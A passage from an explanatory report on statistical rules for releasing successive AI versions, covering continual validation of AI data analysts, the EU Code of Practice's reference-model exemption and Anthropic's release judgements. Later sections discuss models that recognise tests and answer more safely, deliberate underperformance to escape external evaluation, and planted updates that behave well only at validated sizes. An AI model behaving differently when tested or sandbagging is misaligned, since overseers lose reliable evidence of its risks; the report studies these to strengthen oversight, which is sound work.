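The shrinking shares of lifetime risk add little to the number of data sets needed here, because that number depends only on the logarithm of an update's share. In the example with no added errors, each doubling of the update number adds about 265 data sets, and the thousandth update needs 4,050. A developer who can easily simulate data can therefore avoid the loss of power described in the previous section.

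### Updates that need no new simulation

Some updates cannot raise the error rate, so the developer can release them without testing them or using any of the lifetime risk. One example is a change to the format of the reports. Another is a rule that *defers* more of the difficult studies to a human, because a deferral never counts as an error.

The developer may also be able to replace the language model without a new test. The analyst's software can restrict the model to a fixed set of *allowed paths*, each ending in a decision that ordinary code calculates. The developer then validates an *any-path rule*, which declares success if any of the paths would. No matter how the model chooses among the paths, its error rate can't be higher than the rule's.

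Sun and colleagues illustrate this with two tests of whether a therapy prolongs survival, each run at a 2% level. The any-path rule had an upper bound of 4.11%. Choosing between the tests at random gave an error rate of 2.20%, and always choosing whichever test succeeded gave 3.43%. Validating each test separately would not be enough, because errors can add up when the analyst chooses between tests after seeing the data. In a drug example, using a second valid test whenever the first failed raised the error rate from about 5% to 5.87%.

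The any-path rule also makes the validation affordable. Running the full drug-testing agent costs about $1.50 per study, so running 500,000 studies per scenario would cost about $750,000 for one scenario and $700 million for all 936 in the drug example. The researchers instead ran only the code that makes the decisions. They checked it against the full agent on 14 cases, most of them close calls, and the decisions always matched. This is weak evidence by itself, because 14 matches in a random sample would be compatible with a disagreement rate of up to 19%. The guarantee depends mainly on the software keeping the model to the allowed paths.

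### Two experiments

The drug analyst decides whether a generic product delivers the active substance as the original does. The ratio of the two products' average exposures, for example their peak concentrations in the blood, must normally lie between 80% and 125%. European rules widen these limits for drugs whose measured variability is above 30%. If a drug's true variability is just below 30%, the measured value can exceed 30% by chance, and the analyst then wrongly applies the wider limits.

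The product analyst uses the open-source platform GrowthBook. After a 14-day trial, or earlier if its rules allow, it decides whether a new feature has increased the share of users who buy something.

In both experiments, Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as the developer. In each of ten rounds, it saw a performance report and the results of its earlier proposals, then proposed one update, either a new setting or a new decision rule written in code. Sun and colleagues compared five release rules, with 20 runs per rule.

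- *No validation* releases every working update.
- *Static benchmark* tests every update on the same stored simulations, at 95% confidence.
- *Improvement test* releases an update if it significantly increases the share of real effects that the analyst detects. It follows the approach of Sengupta and of Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, whose method is called REUSE.
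- *Learn then Test*, from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, tests a fixed list of configurations once, before the first update. Later updates must come from the part of the list that passed.
- *Continual validation* is the procedure described above.

The table shows how many runs released at least one version with an error rate above 5%, and the highest error rate of any released version. The last column for each analyst gives its final power, meaning the share of real effects it detects. The comparison is with an oracle that has access to the true error rates and releases only valid updates that raise power.

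| Release rule | Drug: runs above 5% | Drug: highest error rate | Drug: power relative to oracle | Product: runs above 5% | Product: highest error rate | Product: power relative to oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No validation | 20 of 20 | 9.8% | 129% | 12 of 20 | 18.3% | 107% |
| Static benchmark | 4 of 20 | 6.0% | 90% | 0 of 20 | 4.4% | 98% |
| Improvement test | 20 of 20 | 9.8% | 134% | 19 of 20 | 81.7% | 255% |
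| Learn then Test | 0 of 20 | 4.5% | 52% | 0 of 20 | 4.3% | 80% |
| Continual validation | 0 of 20 | 4.5% | 82% | 0 of 20 | 4.4% | 96% |

The improvement test did worse than no validation for the product analyst because it selected versions for power without measuring their error rate. The version with the 81.7% error rate checked the results every day and launched the feature if any of several measures or groups of users looked favourable. Lindon, a Netflix researcher, warns that AI agents unintentionally recreate familiar statistical errors like these because they optimise for finding an answer. An improvement test can still be useful if versions must also pass the safety test.

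Learn then Test kept the error rate within the limit, but it could release only configurations on its list, which had 320 for the drug analyst and 384 for the product analyst. This made all the new decision rules that Claude proposed ineligible, 37 for the drug analyst and 18 for the product analyst.

The static benchmark failed in the drug experiment because its stored scenarios did not include Gaussian simulations of drugs with variability of exactly 30%. Every version it released with an error rate above 5% exceeded the limit only in such scenarios. Continual validation added these scenarios as soon as an update used the measured variability. In the product experiment, the stored scenarios happened to cover every update that would have exceeded 5%, and the static benchmark did slightly better than continual validation.

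These results therefore show the value of adding scenarios, but they provide little evidence about the value of fresh data or of dividing the lifetime risk, because with 500,000 data sets per scenario and only ten rounds, there was little opportunity to overfit. The argument for those two features depends on the proof. The 0.5% lifetime risk also depends on the proof, because 20 runs without a false release are compatible with a risk of up to 13.9%.

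### False blocks and the developer's response

Continual validation blocked 81 of the 198 drug updates it tested. Of these, 62 were truly above the validation level and the other 19 were too close to it to tell. It blocked 30 of the 200 product updates, including two whose true error rates were acceptable, at 4.34% and 4.35%. With 100,000 data sets per scenario instead of 500,000, it blocked 17 valid drug updates, and power fell from 82% to 74% of the oracle's. Using 500,000 took about 18 minutes per drug update on one graphics processor.

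Claude often found a safer version of a blocked update. In one drug run, it proposed the wider European limits, which failed with an upper bound of 6.00%. It then kept those limits but deferred any study with measured variability between 25% and 45%, and this version passed at 3.75%. It later narrowed the deferral range to between 28% and 40%, which passed at 4.52%.

In a product run, the AI analyst proposed checking the results daily and launching at the first significant one. The upper bound on the false-positive rate for this plan was 17.0%. The analyst eventually wrote a rule that required a p-value below 0.0004 from day 4 to day 13 and below 0.0414 on day 14, which passed with a bound of 4.16%. The rule is a simple form of the alpha-spending used in drug trials.

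### Scenarios nobody listed

The guarantee covers only the scenarios that the developer simulates. Sun and colleagues also tested the released versions on *off-grid* scenarios that no release rule had used, such as ones with different sample sizes or dropout rates. The product analyst's error rate was at most 4.4% in all 116 scenarios. The drug analyst's error rate was at most 5% in at least 666 of 690 scenarios, and the highest was 5.8%.

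All the drug failures occurred when volunteers with unusually high or low first measurements were more likely to drop out. The validation scenarios assumed that dropout was unrelated to the measurements, so testing more updates on those scenarios would never have revealed the problem. Even the cautious starting version had an error rate of 5.9% in one scenario where dropout depended on the first measurement.

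A candidate update can also pass validation but perform badly in scenarios missing from the list. The researchers wrote four updates that behaved normally for studies with 24, 36 or 48 volunteers, the sizes in the validation scenarios, but used looser rules at some or all other sizes. Continual validation released all four in each of three runs, and error rates at the other sizes reached 9.8%.

Their remedy is to draw additional scenarios at random after freezing the candidate. This works like a test that allows no harmful answers, with whole scenarios in place of prompts. If a candidate exceeds the validation level in 5% of the possible scenarios, the chance that 113 random draws miss all of them is 0.95^113, or 0.3%. The first round used 113 random scenarios and the tenth used 203. With at least 99% probability, every released version then meets the validation level in all the fixed scenarios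 and in at least 95% of the distribution that the random ones are drawn from. Adding the random scenarios blocked all four updates in every run. In separate runs with Claude as the developer, power was 79% of the oracle's, compared with 82% without the random scenarios.

Random draws still leave up to 5% of the distribution uncovered, and the developer has to choose the distribution. The researchers left out dropout related to the measurements because the starting version would have failed on it.

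For some statistical designs, mathematics can fill the gaps between simulated points. Yang, Thompson and Sklar (2022), in *Guarantees for Comprehensive Simulation Assessment of Statistical Methods*, calculate how much an error rate can change across those gaps, given how smoothly the distribution of the data changes. They used this to keep the error rate of a four-arm drug trial within 2.5% over a range of response rates. But their method treats the sample size as fixed, so it would not have caught the four updates above. It also requires a known formula for the distribution of the data, and nobody has one for the requests people send to a chatbot.

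### From data analysts to general models

Fresh test cases are easy to produce for these analysts because the unsafe condition can be specified in advance. The simulator sets the true difference between two drugs, so software can recognise every wrong conclusion without a human judge. A few safety criteria for general models have the same property. For example, a developer could plant a password in simulated documents and automatically check whether an AI agent reveals it. But deciding whether a medical answer is dangerous usually takes judgement, and errors in that judgement would invalidate the exact bounds.

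The closest equivalent for language models is *Lumos* (2025). The developer specifies a distribution of prompts, draws new ones at random and calculates a Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of a safe response. Adding the freeze and the shrinking shares of risk would extend this to a series of versions, though only for that distribution of prompts. Choosing scenarios would also be harder, because a general model can respond to anything in a prompt, whereas the developer of a data analyst can see which new information an update uses and add scenarios that vary it.

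Two of the savings would mostly disappear. A general model has no small set of allowed paths, so an any-path rule would count every harmful answer the model could write, and would fail immediately. There is also no reference model with a proven harm rate, although a developer could test one version very thoroughly and use it as the reference.

When data can't be simulated cheaply, fresh data may not be the best choice. REUSE keeps one test set and tells the developer only which candidates it has released. Like the 2^H calculation for automated testing, it divides the error budget among the possible histories of results, but it allows more error when there have been few releases. With a 5% budget, one candidate per round and three earlier releases, the 24th test has a level of about 0.0000002%. The clean-sheet test of a 1% harm rate would then need about 2,000 prompts, which the developer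 could use for all 24 versions. With fresh prompts and the 6/(π²k²) schedule, the 24th version would need only about 980, but all 24 together would need about 19,000. If experts have to write the prompts, reusing a secret set is much cheaper.

The guarantee also assumes that the system behaves the same in tests as in use. A model that recognised simulated cases and answered them more carefully would pass with an error rate that does not apply to real users. Rerunning an analyst with a 4.5% error rate until it declares success can also raise the chance of a wrong conclusion to 37% within ten attempts. Sun and colleagues therefore allow only one run per study, but a chatbot's users can ask the same question as often as they like.

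Finally, the version in use has to stay frozen. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that current evaluations rely on training being separate from use. An analyst that remembered each study would become a new version after every one and would need to be validated again before the next.

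## European and company rules for releasing new frontier models

Sun and colleagues simulated new test cases with known answers for their data analysts, but developers of general models can rarely do this. They still have to decide whether each new version is safe enough to release. In the European Union, several of the largest developers have agreed to do so under a common code of practice, alongside their own safety policies. One part of the code works like a statistical test, because it lets a new model skip some checks if it scores no higher than an older model on tests of dangerous abilities.

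### The Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers can meet this obligation. Every assessment must cover four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation.

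The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed all of it, and xAI has signed the safety chapter (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). In July 2026, OpenAI described how its safety work follows the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025 and had listed no revised text by September 2026. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the underlying law on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explained who within a company should be responsible for managing risks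 under the Code. The experts who led the drafting recommend reviewing the Code regularly, for example every two years, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

### Similarly safe or safer models

Under Appendix 2 of the Code, a developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model* with regard to a particular risk if three conditions hold:

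1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. On relevant light-weight benchmarks, all its scores are lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error".
3. The developer knows of no difference between the models, for example in their design or safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

The benchmarks measure potentially dangerous abilities, so a lower score counts as safer. If a model qualifies, its developer doesn't have to get an independent external evaluation before release, give outside evaluators free access afterwards, or publish a summary of the model's safety report. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the report's six-monthly updates. The developer still has to assess the risks internally and justify the comparison to the AI Office.

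A reference model must normally have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office must have received its report. Between full assessments, this rule prevents bio-creep, the build-up of small increases from one model to the next. Suppose the reference scores 50% on a benchmark and the margin is three points. Ten successive models could raise the score to 80% if developers could compare each with the last exempt one, but no exempt model can score above 53% if each must be compared with the fully assessed model. A new full assessment can create a reference with higher scores, but the developer then has to show that the risk itself is acceptable, not just that it has hardly changed.

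This protection depends on how one reads the Code, which does not explicitly bar an exempt model from becoming a reference. A developer could argue that such a model has completed everything the Code required of it. However, Appendix 2 treats the skipped checks as unfinished parts of the full assessment, to be done if the exemption lapses. This favours the stricter reading, under which an exempt model cannot be a reference.

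A developer can use a model released before the Code's publication as a reference without a full assessment under the Code. The developer need only know enough about the model, which the Code assumes for the developer's own models, and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The drafters' statement names OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models at the time. This exemption helps little with today's leading models, which are much more capable, but a developer could use it for a smaller model with abilities similar to those of mid-2025 models.

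If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, the safety of every model that relied on it is in doubt. The developer then has six months to find another reference for each of those models or complete the skipped checks.

### What the margin of error does

The Code does not specify how large a "negligible" margin is. Suppose a developer compares a new model with an equally capable reference model on ten benchmarks with independent random errors. Ignoring ties, the new model has a 1 in 2 chance of scoring no higher than the reference on each benchmark. With no margin, its chance of meeting the condition on all ten is therefore 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

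A wider margin makes it easier for equal models to qualify, but also for more dangerous ones. In the table, each model answers a separate random sample of 500 questions per benchmark and gets about half right, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. The columns show how often three kinds of new model would meet the benchmark condition.

| Margin | Equally capable | 3 points better on all ten | 10 points better on one, equal on nine |
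|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |
| 3 points | 15% | 0.1% | 0.25% |
| 6 points | 75% | 15% | 7.9% |
| 10 points | 99% | 87% | 50% |

The developer can use a narrower margin with larger benchmarks. With a two-point margin, each benchmark needs about 5,100 questions for equal models to qualify 80% of the time. Running both models on the same questions could reduce this number.

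The margin in this calculation favours the new model, whereas a non-inferiority test counts uncertainty against it. But the Code also tells developers to allow for measurement error with "a sufficiently wide safety margin", which makes it harder for the new model to qualify. If a developer applied such a margin at the 5% level with the same 500-question benchmarks, the new model would have to score at least 5.2 points below the reference on all ten. A model that was truly more capable on any benchmark would then qualify less than 5% of the time, but a model would have to be almost 12 points weaker on every benchmark to have an 80% chance of qualifying.

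The Code does not explain how to combine the two margins. It also lets developers ignore minor increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk. Two developers with identical scores could therefore reach opposite conclusions, and each could defend its conclusion under the Code.

### Statistical standards in the rest of the Code

The evaluations in a full assessment and the benchmarks used to compare models must have "high scientific and technical rigour". The Code's glossary gives examples of how developers can demonstrate this, including large enough samples, measures of statistical significance and power, repeated runs and keeping test data out of training. The Code sets no significance level, minimum power or sample size. The quicker evaluations that developers run during training don't have to meet this standard of rigour.

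Developers must report all relevant evaluation results to the AI Office, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The AI Office can learn from these samples what a test was like, but little about its result. If 1% of a model's answers are harmful, five random samples will all be harmless 95% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

A developer may release a model only if every identified risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable after allowing for a safety margin. As with the 32 criteria, adding more risks to this rule doesn't raise the chance of a false release for any one candidate. The margin has to account for uncertainties, such as whether tests brought out the model's full abilities and how accurate similar assessments have been. A developer could use that record to learn from errors across versions, for example by widening the margin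 whenever an earlier assessment proves wrong.

But these provisions set no error budget across criteria or versions. If a model's risks are unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards and assess it again, and the Code does not limit the number of attempts. If the new safeguards make no difference, each further attempt gives an unsafe model another chance to pass by luck.

GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that the current requirements give developers considerable discretion. Developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, which makes their evaluations of biological risk difficult to compare. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that developers also decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, without having to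 disclose these as decisions. Both choices affect the chance of a false release, as the clinical trials with repeated looks showed. The Code does require developers to record key decisions in their risk assessments and provide them to the AI Office on request. The AI Office could therefore ask for a developer's stopping rule, but it would have to know to ask, and the public might not see the answer.

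### How Anthropic judges its new models

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds, and a model that crosses one may need stronger safeguards. For biological and chemical weapons, a model crosses the CB-1 threshold if it can help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and the CB-2 threshold if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

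In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 placed the model, "with some uncertainty", above CB-1 but below CB-2. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards and is available only to approved users. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion about that model, partly because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of its weaknesses. The summaries of both cards present these decisions as expert judgements, not as results of a test at a stated significance level.

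Anthropic released the next version on 9 November (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the system card's results from an exercise on biological and other scientific tasks. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still often made errors of judgement. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2 but criticises Anthropic for not saying what result would have crossed the threshold. Without a stated threshold, nobody can calculate the chance of a false release.

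The samples were also small. In one task, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. If the participants were independent, the 95% confidence interval for that share would run from 54% to 96%. The exercise involved teams, so the true uncertainty may be larger.

Whether a result crosses a numerical limit can depend on whether the rule uses the point estimate or the upper bound. One reason Anthropic gave for its decision on Opus 5.5 was that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's AI development. According to Mowshowitz, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated in November that AI was speeding up this work by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. This would fall just below the limit if the rule used the point estimate, but above it if the rule required the upper bound to be below 2. The two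 figures may not measure exactly the same thing, and METR's range is not necessarily a confidence interval. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have treated Mythos 5.2 as crossing the threshold for automated AI research.

For ordinary safety tests, Anthropic does not require a new model to match the old one on every criterion. Opus 5.5 gave slightly fewer harmless answers to single requests than Opus 5 did. In safety tests with longer conversations, it did better on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic released it and disclosed the declines. A rule like the one for 32 criteria would have blocked the release if any true decline exceeded the tolerance, even if other results improved.

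The Opus 5.5 card describes a lower score for election integrity as "within the margin of error", but that doesn't show that the model is equally safe. If each model answers 1,000 prompts and gives acceptable answers to about 95% of them, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about 1.9 points. A measured drop of 1.5 points would be within that margin, but the true drop could be as large as 3.4 points. Dismissing the lower score because it is within the margin would amount to applying the "no detected harm" rule.

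With many comparisons, some apparent declines are likely to be due to chance. Mowshowitz's commentary covers almost 30 numbered parts of the Mythos 5.2 card, on topics ranging from cyberattacks to honesty. Readers need the number of comparisons and the uncertainty interval for each to judge how seriously to take a single bad result.

### Evidence carried over from earlier versions

Anthropic judges some risks partly from evidence about earlier models. For Opus 5.5, it kept the conclusion of its August report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the new ones. This inference is reasonable if the training methods are similar. But as with LORD++, a good record could lead a developer to judge a new model too leniently after a major change in training.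 The report lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models grow.

Anthropic also makes its judgements stricter in response to bad news. In its August report, it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Under LORD++, by contrast, a release that turns out to be unsafe still makes later tests easier to pass. Anthropic also chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards, accepting that they would block some harmless requests.

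External testing can add evidence if the tested model is close enough to the released one. METR (2026) found Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable answers. Its observations date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before release, and concern an early snapshot. Continual validation would require freezing the candidate before this test or repeating the test on the final version.

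### Models that behave differently under test

All these rules assume that a model behaves in tests as it does in use. If it doesn't, a stricter significance level may not help. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 3% of real requests but to only 0.1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises every test prompt, it passes the 299-prompt test for a 1% limit 74% of the time, and the stricter 615-prompt version 54% of the time. Adding more prompts while allowing some harmful answers can make a false release more likely. With 2,000 prompts and up to 12 harmful answers allowed, the model passes almost every time.

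Recent models often recognise tests. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's automated safety audits of Mythos 5.2. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal states, and an AI judge scored each transcript for signs that awareness of the test had shaped a substantive choice. The judge found such signs in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. According to cheema, the system card gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model look safer, or by how much.

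A developer could allow for this by counting only the unaffected answers. If 43% of 299 harmless answers reflected awareness of the test, about 170 would remain, enough to support a limit of 1.75% but not 1%. The developer would need about 525 prompts to support the 1% limit. This correction works only if the audit finds every affected answer and the remaining prompts are representative of real use. Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that awareness of testing may be more common than it believes.

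A model could also detect that it is being evaluated and deliberately underperform, which the Code counts as deception. This would be a particular problem for the Code's comparison with a reference model, because low scores help a model to qualify. Suppose the reference model scores 12% on a test of dangerous research skills, and a new model that could score 16% deliberately scores 10%. The new model would meet the benchmark condition and might then avoid the external evaluation that could have revealed its real ability. The Code requires developers to use advanced methods to minimise deception during evaluations, but it sets no numerical standard for how well those methods must work.

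Developers need tests that are both realistic and large enough, because even a realistic test can miss harmful behavior by chance. A model that cannot tell tests from real use and gives harmful answers 3% of the time still has a 22% chance of giving 50 harmless answers in a row. A larger sample reduces that chance but doesn't make a test more realistic.

A developer also needs a large sample to find out whether a model behaves differently when tested. Detecting a drop like the one from 16% to 10%, with 80% power at the 5% level, takes about 490 independent graded items that look like tests and another 490 that look like ordinary use. The developer could make consistency a separate criterion and require evidence that the gap between test-like and ordinary versions of the same tasks is below a set tolerance. This consistency test could use the full significance level, because the candidate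 would have to pass it as well as all the others. It would still miss any difference that appears only in situations the developer did not think to imitate.

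## One release programme worked through under each rule

The frontier developers' policies set no error rates, so a direct comparison of the rules needs an invented programme. A developer plans 24 versions of a model and tests each on 20 criteria, with a limit of 1% harmful answers per criterion. Every test uses fresh, independent prompts, the grading is correct, and the model behaves in tests as it does in use. The developer applies the clean-sheet test to each criterion, using enough prompts, n, that 0.99^n is at most the test's level. A version must pass all 20 criteria to be released, so the developer can test each criterion at the version's full level.

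### Version 24

The fixed rule tests every version at 5%. Equal division splits a 5% budget among the 24 versions, and the schedule 6δ/(π²t²) spreads the same budget over an endless series of versions. LORD++ uses the weights and starting wealth from the earlier examples. The table's last column is for a good version, whose harm rate is 0.01% on every criterion, a hundredth of the limit.

| Rule | Level for version 24 | Prompts per criterion | Good version passes all 20 |
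|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 5% | 5% | 299 | 55% |
| Equal division | 0.21% | 615 | 29% |
| Schedule | 0.0053% | 981 | 14% |
| LORD++ after 23 releases | 4.87% | 301 | 55% |
| LORD++ after no releases | 0.0026% | 1,049 | 12% |

Under the schedule, the good version must give 19,620 harmless answers in a row, but it gives an average of about two harmful ones in that many. If all 24 versions were this good, the developer would release about 13 of them under the fixed rule, seven under equal division and five under the schedule. As Cho and Sun point out, a rule that never released anything would make no false releases, so a low false-release rate means little without the release rate for good candidates.

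The next table shows the chance of at least one false release in the whole programme. Each unsafe version is exactly at the 1% limit on one criterion and harmless on the others. In the last column, the developer has released the first 12 versions, all of them good.

| Rule | All 24 versions unsafe | 12 good releases, then 12 unsafe versions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed 5% | 70% | 46% |
| Equal division | 4.8% | 2.5% |
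| Schedule | 4.8% | 0.12% |
| LORD++ | 2.4% | 10% |

LORD++ becomes more lenient after good releases, so it is the strictest rule when every version is unsafe. After 12 good releases, it is about four times as likely as equal division to let an unsafe version through.

### More prompts instead of a clean sheet

Most of the false blocks come from requiring zero harmful answers. With 2,000 prompts per criterion, the developer can allow a few and still meet every level in the first table.

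| Rule for version 24 | Harmful answers allowed in 2,000 | 0.01% version passes all 20 | 0.1% version passes all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 5% | 12 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Equal division | 8 | over 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Schedule | 4 | over 99.9% | 34% |

The strictest level, LORD++ after no releases, also allows four. The schedule blocks a version with a harm rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, two times in three. With 3,000 prompts and up to ten harmful answers allowed, the same version passes over 99% of the time, even at the strictest level.

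As with the AI data analysts, strict levels need few extra tests, because the number grows only with log(1/α). In the clean-sheet test, n is roughly 100 × ln(1/α), so halving the level adds 69 prompts and dividing it by ten adds 229. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) has the same factor in a test of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task with several steps. If the agent must get k steps right in a row and has B attempts, showing that it succeeds with probability at most ε takes roughly

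ln(1/α) × (B/ε)^(1/k)

audit responses without a success. For two steps, 100 attempts and a 1% limit, that is about 300 responses at the 5% level and 985 at the schedule's level for version 24.

Testing 2,000 prompts per criterion costs fairly little if software grades the answers. If an expert spends five minutes on each answer, grading all 20 criteria takes about 3,300 hours per version, compared with about 500 hours for the 299-prompt test.

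Expert red-teaming, in which people actively try to draw out harmful behaviour, costs even more. Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because the expert chooses each prompt in light of earlier answers. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign finds harm in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so an unsafe version passes k independent campaigns with probability 0.1^k. For a single criterion, version 24 needs two campaigns under the fixed rule, three under equal division and five under the schedule. The whole programme needs 48, 72 and 97 campaigns respectively. Extra campaigns also block more acceptable versions, which pass two campaigns 81% of the time but pass five only 59% of the time. To use this calculation, the developer has to measure the detection rate, 90% here, on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur finds that almost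 no laboratory reports this rate.

### Should the number of versions matter?

Suppose version 24 has given 400 harmless answers on every criterion. It passes if the developer tests it at 5% and fails if the developer divides the error budget among 24 versions, although the evidence about it is the same in both cases. *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments* (Perneger, 1998) calls this kind of dependence on other tests the method's main weakness.

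Rothman (1990), in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*, argues that routine correction assumes chance explains everything researchers find. If many of the effects are real, correction mostly makes researchers miss them. The equivalent assumption in release testing is that every candidate is unsafe. For a developer whose candidates are nearly all safe, a stricter significance level prevents few false releases and causes many false blocks. Rothman (2014), in *Six Persistent Research Misconceptions*, calls it "absurd" to trade one error for the other without estimating how common each is and how much harm it does.

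Rubin (2024), in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*, objects that running more tests makes at least one false positive more likely but does not change the chance of one on any particular test. Rubin therefore accepts correction only when a single success among several tests would be enough to support the researcher's joint conclusion. On this view, someone deciding whether to use version 24 has no reason to care how many other versions the developer tested.

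A lifetime budget also penalises developers who test more often. A developer that plans two large updates can test each at the 2.5% level, which takes 368 prompts per criterion. One that plans 24 small updates needs 615 for each, although a small update may well be less risky. The second developer could avoid the stricter level by calling its next model a new product and starting a new budget.

Researchers have the same difficulty deciding which tests belong together. Pawitan and Sjölander (2020), in *Dealing with multiple testing*, describe a cancer drug study with ten outcomes. The lowest p-value, for a measure of patients' general functioning, was 0.007, which becomes 0.07 after Bonferroni correction. But if the researchers gave another group only the data for that measure, that group could apparently report the same result as significant.

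The FDA's *Master Protocols for Drug and Biological Product Development* (2026), a revised draft, generally does not recommend correcting across different drugs in a shared trial, but does recommend correcting across outcomes for the same drug. *Multiplicity adjustments in parallel-group multi-arm trials sharing a control group* (Molloy and colleagues, 2022) would also correct across doses of one drug, even in separate trials, because success at any dose would support a claim that the drug works. According to the *Statistical analysis plan for the motor neuron disease systematic multi-arm adaptive randomised trial*, the MND-SMART investigators originally planned to control the family-wise error rate across treatments, but dropped the plan after early 2021, when they saw a consensus forming against it. Others still see a use for correction when a trial tests many treatments. *Online error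 control for platform trials* (Robertson, 2022) found that online procedures can make false positives much less likely than uncorrected testing does, with noticeably more power than Bonferroni division.

Model versions resemble both cases. Repeated attempts at one release are like doses of one drug, since the developer needs only one attempt to pass. Once a version is out, the next release is more like a new drug, with its own benefits and risks. This supports dividing the level among attempts at the same release, but not necessarily among successive releases.

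In *Statistical Principles for Platform Trials*, Cui, Ouyang and colleagues (2023) defend using the same significance level for every drug on public policy grounds. By their account, US regulators accept five wrong approvals per 100 ineffective drugs, however many drugs companies test. They reject false discovery rate control because effective drugs would make it easier for ineffective ones to be approved, as happens with LORD++. If a trial tests one drug that is certain to succeed and one that does nothing, the second could have a 10% chance of approval while the false discovery rate is still 5%. The regulators' standard would allow an average of 1.2 false releases in the invented programme if all 24 versions were unsafe.

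Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus (2021), in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, base the decision on what testing costs the company. In their model, a regulator wants to discourage companies from testing worthless products in the hope that one passes by chance. If J tests cost C in total and each pass is worth b to the company, the level for each test should be C/(bJ). Suppose a test costs $1 million and a pass is worth $20 million. The level for a single test is then 5%. If the company can test ten variants for the same $1 million, the level for each should be 0.5%, but if every variant costs another $1 million, the level stays at 5%. Using published costs of drug trials, they calculate levels of 3.2% for two tests and 2.6% for three, falling towards 1.4% as the number grows. By this reasoning, cheap variants of one AI model need a stricter test than separately trained versions. But the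 rule is designed around the company's incentives, and an honest developer can also release an unsafe version by chance.

### The case for a lifetime budget

The critics' argument is weakest when one mistake could outweigh everything else the programme achieves. Readers can check and discard a false scientific finding, but a developer may be unable to undo the harm from a release. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats irreversible loss of human control over AI as a hazard that grows with each stronger model and with the time models are in use. The people it would affect care whether this catastrophe ever happens, whichever version causes it, so the probability that matters is the one across all versions. For a cumulative hazard H, that probability is 1 − e^(−H). If each of 24 versions adds 0.05 to H, the probability is 70%. To keep it at 5%, each version can add only about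 0.0021, almost the same as the level under equal division.

Frane answers Rothman's point about chance explaining everything by noting that Bonferroni division limits the probability of any false positive even when only some of the null hypotheses are true. The lifetime guarantee in release testing therefore holds whether one version is unsafe or all of them are. *The Contribution of Bayesian Methods in Solving the Paradoxes* criticises correction in research but accepts that it makes sense for factories that accept or reject whole batches. A release decision is more like accepting or rejecting a batch than like a scientific finding. But the factory's correction protects good batches from wrongful rejection, whereas a lifetime budget protects users from bad versions.

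Most false releases would not be catastrophic, so the developer could apply the lifetime budget only to the most serious criteria. If two of the 20 criteria use equal division and the other 18 use the fixed 5% level, the clean-sheet tests need 6,612 prompts per version instead of 12,300, and the good version passes 52% of the time instead of 29%. The chance of ever releasing a version that violates either of the two serious criteria stays below 5%.

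### Weighing expected losses

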